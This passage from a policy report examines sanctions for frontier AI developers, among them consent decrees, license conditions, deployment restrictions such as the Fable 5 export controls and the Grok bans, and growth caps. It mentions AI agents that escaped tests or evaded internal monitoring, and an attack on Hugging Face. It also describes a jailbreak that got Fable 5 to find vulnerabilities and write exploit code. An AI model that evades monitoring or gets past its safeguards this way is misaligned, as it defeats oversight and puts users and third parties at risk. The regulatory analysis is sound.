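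The decree could also settle in advance what happens after a breach. Environmental decrees often include stipulated penalties, fixed daily sums the company agrees to pay if it misses a deadline. Suppose a developer has to fix its monitoring by March 1 and agrees to pay $1 million a day for the first 10 days of delay, $5 million a day for the next 20, and $20 million a day after that. It also agrees to stop the risky tests after day 30 until the monitor approves the fix. A 45-day delay would cost it $410 million and halt those tests for about two weeks. The authority wouldn't have to decide each time whether to escalate, so the developer would have less reason to expect it to back down.

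Few people could monitor compliance with such a decree well. METR has shown that it can investigate OpenAI's agents, and government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute have similar skills. But many experts have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or might want a job at one. A judge could appoint a former judge or regulator to lead the team and hire technical specialists under stricter rules, including a ban on owning shares in any frontier developer or working for one in the two years after the monitoring ends. The developer could pay into an account that the court controls, so that the monitor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, its licensed verifiers would be natural candidates, although a verifier shouldn't monitor a developer whose safety measures it has already approved.

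The monitor would see trade secrets and security weaknesses that criminals could use. It could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and send a confidential report to the judge and the state. A public version should list each duty and show whether the developer met it. The parties would need to agree to this arrangement at the start. In 2017 a federal appeals court kept a monitor's report on the bank HSBC secret, because the bank had settled through a deferred prosecution agreement and the report wasn't a document the court had to rule on.

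### Are courts too slow and inexpert?

Courts are slow. California counties and cities spent 19 years on a public nuisance case against lead paint makers before it settled for $305 million in 2019. A frontier model could be obsolete long before a case like that reached trial.

A judge can grant a temporary order within days, but only if the authority shows early that it has a strong case, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence. Most of the delay comes before a decree exists. Once a developer has agreed to specific duties and a monitor is inside the company, a dispute over a missed deadline could take only weeks. A quick settlement with moderate terms may therefore protect the public better than winning the whole case in 2030.

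OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is more troubling. A decree binds only one company, and that company has a strong reason to resist if its rivals can run the same tests without an engineer's approval. California could reduce this problem by seeking similar commitments from the other developers.

Lack of expertise is easier to fix. The 2002 antitrust decree against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, those two chose the third, and Microsoft paid for the committee. When Microsoft fell behind in producing technical documents that competitors needed, the judge extended the decree, which ended in 2011, three and a half years later than planned. But the decree barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court. An AI decree should allow this so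 that the state doesn't have to prove again what its monitor has already found.

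## How can a regulator tighten the conditions of a permission?

A regulator that licenses a firm can add duties to the license without revoking it. The firm keeps operating under rules that cost it money or restrict what it can do, and the regulator lifts them once the firm shows that it has fixed the problem. A consent decree can impose similar duties, but it needs the company's agreement and a judge's signature, whereas a licensing authority can usually act alone, subject to appeal.

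A fine, by contrast, is over once the firm has paid it. Suppose a developer has paid a $500 million fine but still has weak security that would cost $100 million to repair. The fine is gone whether or not it makes the repair, so only the fear of another fine gives it a reason to act. If a license condition instead costs it $20 million a month until it makes the repair, the repair pays for itself within five months of the condition ending. The right condition also protects the public during the repair.

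### Commonwealth Bank's extra capital

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, for repeatedly breaking anti-money-laundering law. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, then appointed a three-person panel to find out what was wrong inside the bank.

The panel's report came out on May 1, 2018. As APRA (2018) summarized it, years of profit had "dulled the senses of the institution." The board did not challenge executives enough about risks such as misconduct and failed controls, and it was unclear who was responsible for those risks. The compliance team lacked resources, and bad outcomes for customers had little effect on senior managers' pay. The bank's framework for managing these risks worked better on paper than in practice.

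APRA responded by adding A$1 billion (about US$753 million at the time) to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. The bank had to fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing, but it did not have to hand over any money.

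The add-on lowered the bank's main capital ratio from 10.4 to 10.1 percent, according to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA to implement all recommendations of APRA’s Prudential Inquiry* (2018). The bank would have needed roughly A$1.3 billion of new capital to restore the ratio. Assuming shareholders' money costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the extra cost would be A$65 million a year, less than 1 percent of the bank's profit, and about A$230 million over the add-on's whole life. The bank also paid a A$700 million fine in 2018 to settle the money-laundering case. The add-on was therefore probably much cheaper than the fine, but it remained in place for more than four years.

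Alongside the add-on, the bank gave APRA an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce. The bank had 60 days to agree with APRA on a plan that addressed each of the panel's 35 recommendations, with a timeline and an executive responsible for each action. An independent reviewer approved by APRA would report every three months. Finishing the plan counted significantly in executives' performance reviews. The bank could apply to have all or part of the add-on removed when it thought it could prove compliance.

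The plan contained 156 milestones. *CBA on track to meet prudential inquiry requirements* (Hastie, 2019) reports that the reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, had assessed 65 of them as complete and effective by August 2019. APRA halved the add-on in November 2020. It said its own checks on risk management, pay and culture supported Promontory's account of significant progress, but the bank still had to embed the changes across the whole group (APRA, 2020).

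Promontory closed the last milestone in September 2021, but APRA kept the remaining A$500 million in place for another year while it tested whether the improvements would last. APRA removed it on September 30, 2022, once it was satisfied that the improvements had lasted (APRA, 2022).

### Why the release test worked

The panel turned its complaint about the bank's culture into recommendations, and the bank turned those into milestones, so both sides could count what remained. If the condition had been only "improve your culture", the bank could not have proved that it had complied, and APRA could have kept the add-on forever or dropped it arbitrarily. Partial release rewarded the bank halfway through a long program. The final year made it harder for the bank to impress the reviewer and then relax.

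It also helped that two bodies judged the work. The bank appointed Promontory, which might have wanted more of the bank's business, but APRA did its own checks before releasing any capital.

The reforms seem to have lasted. Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) found that the bank had sustained the improvements in all 15 areas it examined. This evidence is limited because the bank commissioned the review and Promontory was partly checking its own earlier assessment. Some of the reform would surely have happened without the add-on, since the bank had a new chief executive in 2018 and a national public inquiry was exposing misconduct across Australian banking.

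APRA later used the same sanction on Australia's three other big banks, with mixed results. It imposed a A$500 million capital add-on on National Australia Bank in July 2019 and removed it in March 2024 (APRA, 2024). Westpac received two add-ons of A$500 million each in 2019. APRA lifted them one at a time as the bank completed a six-year program, according to Broker News' *APRA lifts $500m capital add-on as Westpac completes risk overhaul*.

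By contrast, APRA increased ANZ's add-on from A$500 million in 2019 to A$750 million in 2024 and A$1 billion in April 2025 because the weaknesses persisted, according to FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ*. A bank that still has the problem after five years may have found the sanction cheap enough to tolerate. But APRA could make it more expensive without threatening the license of a bank that Australia could hardly do without.

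### Conditions for an AI developer

An AI regulator with a license to work with could choose among at least six conditions:

| Condition | Failure it addresses | What could justify lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent outside evaluation | The developer's tests missed a dangerous capability or came too late | Its results match the outside evaluators' for several models in a row |
| Resident inspectors | It reported incidents late or left some out | A year of complete reports, checked against the inspectors' records |
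| Security upgrades by a fixed date | Model weights were easy to steal | Hired attackers cannot reach the weights |
| Approval before internal use of a new model | Agents escaped tests or evaded monitoring inside the company | Monitoring catches deliberately planted misbehavior at an agreed rate |
| A lower risk threshold for pausing | Its tests understate what its models can do | Better tests agree with outside results |
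| Advance notice of large training runs | It trained a model before safeguards for it were ready | Safeguards are ready on time for the next two runs |

Limits on the developer's size, or on who may use its models, are also possible conditions, but they raise problems of their own.

The lower threshold for pausing is the least obvious of the six. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to pause if a model completes half the steps in a test of dangerous biology work. Outside evaluators then get the same model to score 15 percentage points higher than the developer did. A model that scores 49 percent on the developer's test, just under the threshold, may therefore be capable of 64 percent. The regulator can restore the original margin of safety by lowering the threshold to 35 percent until the developer improves its test.

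Some of these conditions would burden developers much more than others. Advance notice of a training run requires little more than a confidential letter. Requiring approval for internal use could slow a developer down a lot, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. If each approval took three weeks and a developer finished four models a year, its researchers would spend 12 weeks a year waiting for better tools. This delay would give the developer a strong incentive to fix the monitoring. Approval for internal use also best fits OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, since the agents ran on experimental models and a check before public release would have come too late.

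American nuclear plants and the largest banks already have inspectors who work on site every day. At a frontier AI developer, such inspectors would make the other conditions easier to enforce and shorten the time a violation can stay hidden.

APRA could raise or lower the capital add-on in small steps. None of the six works quite like that, and the nearest equivalent might be a refundable deposit. Mining regulators often require a bond that they release as the company restores the land. An AI regulator could hold $2 billion and return a quarter of it each time the developer completed a quarter of its repairs.

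### Who should write the conditions?

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that policymakers start with high-level principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers apply these principles while the government urgently built its own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

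Schuett and colleagues reason that safety practices are still immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that a regulator with limited expertise can judge whether a company's practice is good enough more easily than it can write a detailed rule. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

Tighter license conditions fit this proposal well. Developers keep their freedom as long as they apply the principles sensibly, and one that fails to do so gets specific rules before its competitors do. That developer could still draft the rules itself, as Commonwealth Bank drafted its own plan, provided that the regulator approves them and decides what counts as finishing the required work. The weak point is that a regulator short of expertise may be unable to judge a developer's practices. APRA relied partly on a consultant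 even though it had known the industry it was supervising for decades.

### Conditions without a license

American authorities cannot do most of this today because they have no license to attach conditions to. The accord that developers signed with the White House in September does not change this, because it keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the government runs an unpublished licensing system, as Conner and other critics argue, officials may already be setting conditions in private, but outsiders could not tell what a developer had to do to have them lifted.

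Registration could serve as a substitute if a legislature let the authority refuse or suspend it, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

The government can also set terms as a customer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a proposal, criticizes the Pentagon for spending nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work without the kind of testing rules that apply to weapons. Such rules would be sensible, but these contracts give the government only modest leverage. The spending equals about a day and a half of OpenAI's current revenue, and a developer that found the terms too strict could turn down the contract.

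Lawsuits offer more scope to impose conditions. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That restriction would work like a license condition, but Florida has to win or settle first. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, according to the same team's *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The commission's investigations often end in orders that control a company's conduct for years.

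A legislature could also give an authority the power to order corrections without creating a license, as South Korea's did. The same power would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves when a developer refuses recommended fixes.

### Two proposals for stricter oversight

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that would come close to creating a permission. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal safety standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards and update them regularly. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would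 get "heightened review and oversight."

That extra oversight is a precaution, since it would apply to a careful developer too. The framework would need a second trigger, based on the developer's record, to work as a graduated sanction. The framework has no legislative text yet. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

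The November proposal would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months and set required safeguards for each level, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. A scale like this would make tightening quicker and less arbitrary because the next set of conditions would already exist. For example, a regulator could require a developer that misreported its test results to treat all its models as one level more hazardous until its reports were reliable again.

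### Do conditions pile up, soften or go out of date?

Officials have little reason to remove a condition. If they lift one and an accident follows, people will blame them, but few will notice if they keep an unnecessary one. After several incidents, a developer could be working under dozens of conditions, including some whose purpose nobody remembers. Giving each condition an expiry date would help, as long as the countdown pauses whenever the developer misses a deadline. Otherwise the developer could ignore the condition until it expires.

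Conditions could accumulate even faster if several authorities impose them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework should override state law because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A single list of conditions under one lead authority would be easier to follow, but overriding state law now could weaken the lawsuits in California and Florida before any federal authority is ready to impose its own conditions.

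Conditions may also become negotiable. The developer knows its systems better than the regulator does, so it can offer a cheaper fix, ask for more time, and then argue that it has done enough. Inspectors who spend years at one company may also come to share its views. Some negotiation is useful because the developer may know a better fix. The regulator can limit these risks by publishing the release test at the start, rotating its inspectors, and raising the cost of the condition if the developer misses a milestone, as APRA eventually did with ANZ.

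The speed of AI development is harder to deal with, because a condition that names a particular model or test could be useless within months. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Commonwealth Bank took more than three years to complete its plan, and a frontier developer would have replaced its models several times in that period.

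A regulator can write a condition that states the result it wants. "Outside attackers must not be able to copy the weights of your most capable model" will still make sense next year, while a list of approved security products may not. The tests for compliance would need updating with each new model, and the developer may reasonably complain that the requirements keep changing. The regulator should therefore change the tests only when the models change, and give credit for repairs the developer has already proved. It should also set short deadlines for repair plans. A developer can fix its monitoring or incident reports in a few months. If a problem would take three years to repair, a condition that lets the developer keep training more powerful models in the meantime is probably too mild.

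## How can deployment be restricted without withdrawing a model?

A deployment restriction limits who may use a model, for what, where or how, but otherwise leaves it in service. It therefore affects customers directly, whereas Commonwealth Bank's customers hardly noticed its capital add-on.

### What a restriction can limit

| Limit on | How the developer carries it out | How an authority could check |
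|---|---|---|
| Users | Admits only approved accounts | Compare the approved list with login and billing records |
| Purposes | Trains the model to refuse, and screens requests and answers | Have testers try forbidden requests |
| Places | Blocks internet addresses and payment cards from a country | Try to log in from there |
| Features | Switches off a tool, such as image editing | Try the tool from an ordinary account |
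| Access channel | Offers the model only through, say, its interface for software developers (the API) | Look for the model in other products and at resellers |
| Volume | Caps the requests each account can make | Compare usage logs with computing records |
| Use inside the developer | Lets only some staff and AI agents run the model | Inspect internal access logs on site |

Switching off a feature is usually the simplest restriction. Blocking a country is also quick, but users can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Volume caps can slow a rival that is copying a model by collecting its answers. The rival may open hundreds of accounts to get around the caps, so the developer has to link accounts that behave alike. A developer's own use of its model is the hardest to check because the developer owns the model, the computers and the logs.

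A developer can more easily limit access to a hundred named organizations than keep out a category of people, because an approved list saves it from having to identify everyone else. It still has to watch for customers who share their access.

Restricting a model's use by purpose is difficult because an engineer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send the same request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of defense. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers (automated systems that screen for misuse) check its output as the model generates it. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the model may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI can also review the account for patterns of misuse.

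These filters can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose users send a model 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attempts to build a cyberattack. A filter that catches 99 percent of those attempts and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other requests will stop 990 attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests. An authority should therefore measure both how many forbidden requests get through and how much legitimate work the filter blocks.

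Nearly all of these restrictions depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, remove its safeguards and use it for any purpose. The developer can't see those users, count their requests or recall the copies. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* similarly argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software lacks. An authority can still stop large cloud companies from hosting an open model, but private copies will remain, so most of the useful restrictions have to come before release.

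### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

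David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

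The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

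Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Was the danger serious enough?

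The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It argued that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would essentially stop all developers from releasing new models.

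If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown kept little from attackers, who could use another model. The government's best answer is that Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, so a small gap in those safeguards might have led to a larger one, and officials couldn't rule this out on June 12. That would justify restricting Fable for a few days while experts investigated, but it is a weaker justification for keeping it from the public for 18 days.

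### Can a government treat access as an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this order was unprecedented. Kessler said the letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

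The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

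Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules require an actual release of technology, and that the chance of copying something later isn't usually enough. This weakens one possible reply from Commerce, that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The regulation Lutnick cited is also about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, while his letter covered foreign nationals of every country.

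Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that negotiation may often get a developer faster results.

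### How a partial restriction became a full one

Americans lost access to Fable 5, even though Lutnick's letter did not forbid them to use it, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. An internet address or a payment card doesn't reveal a person's nationality. A restriction by country would have been much easier to carry out, but it would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States.

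HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Collecting this information could make a similar order easier to follow, but users would lose some privacy.

An authority that wants a milder option than a shutdown should find out in advance which users and features a developer can cut off separately. It could require each developer to maintain controls that restrict access by country, verified organization and feature, and to test them once a year. Without this requirement, developers may have a reason not to build the controls, because the authority will hesitate to issue a partial order if the developer can comply only by shutting the model down globally.

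### OpenAI's limited preview

The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its release, so no existing user lost access. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). They could use it through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*).

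OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI scheduled the release for the next day. The preview lasted about 13 days, nearly as long as the controls on Fable, but caused far less disruption. OpenAI could also easily enforce a short list of named customers.

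Both measures were precautions. Commerce acted on Fable and Mythos because it saw a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and the White House cited security concerns about GPT-5.6. Neither Commerce nor the White House had shown that the developer broke a rule, although some critics suspected a political motive in Anthropic's case. The June 30 letter comes closer to a graduated sanction, because Anthropic could face the controls again if it breaks its commitments.

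OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, but it accepted them two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. It might have agreed without that precedent. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That threat was more believable because the government had already used the controls once. A court ruling that access to a model isn't an export would weaken it.

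### Orders against ChatGPT and Grok

Privacy and online safety authorities have restricted chatbots over suspected or actual legal violations. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited a leak of user data, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy. In April the authority published the measures OpenAI had to take before it could resume. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

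The cases against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, concern a single feature. In late 2025, Musk's social network X began letting users edit posted photos with Grok, and many used it to undress real people in the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. X had not identified Grok as a risk in any of the three annual risk reports it had published under EU law.

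Indonesia blocked the whole Grok chatbot on January 10, 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Malaysia followed within a day and the Philippines on January 15. Malaysia's block was an escalation, because regulators had already warned X, according to the Lowy Institute.

X agreed to add safety measures, and Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok by January 26, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia restored access on February 1, ending a three-week block, when X promised to obey Indonesian law, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Indonesian officials said they would keep checking whether the measures worked and could block Grok again, Marketing-Interactive reports.

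In the Netherlands, Offlimits, a group that fights online abuse, took X and xAI to court over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. The companies said their filters now stopped such images, but Offlimits had produced a video of an undressed person shortly before the hearing, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). On March 26, an Amsterdam court banned the companies from using Grok to undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that X also may not offer Grok on its platform for as long as people can still use it to make illegal images. Both companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

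A company that disobeys this order owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The penalty stops growing after 100 days, so controlling a determined violator would require a further step.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives. As with Fable, a developer that can't tell which people an order covers may have to change the service for everyone. That seems like a good result here, because no customer has a legitimate use for undressing people in photos without their consent.

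Vergnolle notes that the European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok early in the year and had not finished it by December 3. The Digital Omnibus ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week, but she questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

### What restrictions cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access with almost no warning. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering defensive work. European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, according to Semafor. Attackers could still use other, unrestricted models.

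Restrictions can also hinder the developer's own safety work. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees from the model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Anthropic's foreign staff did not regain permission to use Mythos 5 until the June 26 letter. An authority should normally exempt people who are repairing or testing a model, and require supervision if it distrusts the developer.

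The shutdown could also discourage outside testing. If one report of a minor bypass can take a model off the market, its developer may invite fewer outsiders to attack its safeguards, and friendly testers may not report what they find. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easily others could discover it or turn it into an attack. An authority could use such a score to decide whether a bypass warrants a small restriction on one feature or a shutdown. The government should set the scale itself, because developers benefit from low scores.

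Restrictions can make a later revocation less disruptive by prompting customers to plan for it. After the Fable shutdown, for example, HSF Kramer advised businesses to prepare for a sudden loss of important AI tools.

### When restrictions lead to repairs

Italy's order worked quickly because it listed what OpenAI had to do, and OpenAI could do most of it within weeks. Anthropic got no such list at the start. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Sacks had said that the administration wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The final letter also relied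 on broad promises about future models, however, so another developer could not use it to tell which repairs would be enough.

Before an authority restores access to a model, it should try to get past the new safeguards itself rather than rely on the developer's promises. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines restored Grok after X promised safeguards, but in a Dutch test weeks later, Offlimits could still get past the filters. X's safeguards in Asia could have been different, so the test may not show that X broke its promises there, but it does show the risk of relying on them.

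The Amsterdam court set a more demanding test. Its platform ban lasts as long as anyone can still misuse Grok in this way. Taken literally, this test may be impossible to pass, because developers don't know how to stop every attempt to bypass a model's safeguards. A developer that can't pass has less reason to spend money trying. A better rule would set a maximum success rate for skilled testers over a fixed number of attempts, with a much lower limit for child abuse images than for minor software flaws.

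Like a license condition, a restriction leads to a repair only if it costs the developer more than the repair would. A developer that loses a feature worth $1 billion a year has good reason to spend $100 million to restore it. If the feature brings in only $10 million a year, the developer will probably abandon it. Abandoning it still protects the public if the fault lies in the feature, but it doesn't fix careless testing that affects every other product. To get that fixed, the authority would need to restrict more of the developer's business.

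## Could a regulator cap a developer's growth, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo?

A growth cap lets a firm keep all of its current business but stops it from growing. It burdens the whole company with little effect on existing customers. The best-known cap was imposed on Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, and lasted more than seven years.

### The order against Wells Fargo

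Between 2011 and 2015, Wells Fargo opened roughly 1.5 million accounts that customers had not authorized. In September 2016, two federal agencies and the Los Angeles city attorney fined the bank $185 million (The WBK Firm, *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*), about three days' profit.

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises Wells Fargo's parent company, forbade the company to grow, a step that Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* calls unprecedented. The Federal Reserve (2018) blamed a strategy that had put growth ahead of managing risk, so that serious compliance failures never reached the board of directors. Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors within the year, and every current director had to sign the order. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans.

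The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total assets at the level it had reported for the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Each quarter, the company's average assets over that quarter and the one before had to stay under the cap, so a brief spike would not break the order. The figures came from a standard report the company already filed.

To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to submit two plans within 60 days, one for better oversight by the board and one for managing compliance and operational risk. The Federal Reserve had to accept the plans, the company had to carry them out, and an outside expert had to review the results by September 30, 2018. The cap would end when the Federal Reserve confirmed in writing that it was satisfied. A second outside review would later check whether the improvements had lasted, but lifting the cap did not depend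 on it. If progress was too slow, the Federal Reserve could impose further limits.

### What it cost

Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). That was less than 2 percent of the $22.2 billion it had earned the year before. The bank planned to give up some corporate deposits and trading assets to make room for its core business.

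A growth cap costs a bank more each year it lasts. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 5 percent a year and earned 1 percent on the extra assets, it lost about $1 billion of profit in the first year and $8 billion in the seventh, for a total of about $30 billion. This is an illustration, since a capped bank can swap poor assets for better ones. But JPMorgan Chase, its largest rival, grew from $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo stayed about the same size. Some of that gap would have opened without the cap, because a bank with a damaged reputation loses business.

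The cap also interfered with pandemic relief. In April 2020, Congress wanted banks to lend quickly to small businesses hurt by the pandemic, so the Federal Reserve had to exempt those loans from the cap.

### Why it took seven years

The order provided for a first outside review within eight months, but the bank's problems extended well beyond the fake accounts. In April 2018 the regulator of national banks, the OCC (2018), found compliance failings across the bank that it called "reckless." The chief executive resigned in 2019, and his successor, Charlie Scharf, started that October. In a December 2022 filing, Wells Fargo (2022) reported a $1.7 billion penalty over car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. The penalty shows how much the bank still had to resolve almost five years into the cap, but most of those matters were several years old, so it isn't evidence that misconduct continued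 under the cap.

The design of the cap may have contributed too. It cost Wells Fargo little at the start, when strong pressure would have been most useful. It also had no provision for partial relief, whereas Australia's regulator halved Commonwealth Bank's capital add-on once the bank had done much of its remedial work.

The Federal Reserve removed the cap on June 3, 2025, after studying the outside reviews and completing its own assessment of the bank (Federal Reserve, *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025). The bank's shares surged, Bloomberg reported in *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026 and said the repairs had "spanned nearly a decade."

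Wells Fargo did reform, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the cap. *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (regreport.info, 2025) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. Other regulators also had their own orders in force at the time. The cap's clearest achievement was keeping a badly controlled bank from growing while it was slow to fix its controls.

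### TD Bank and Boeing

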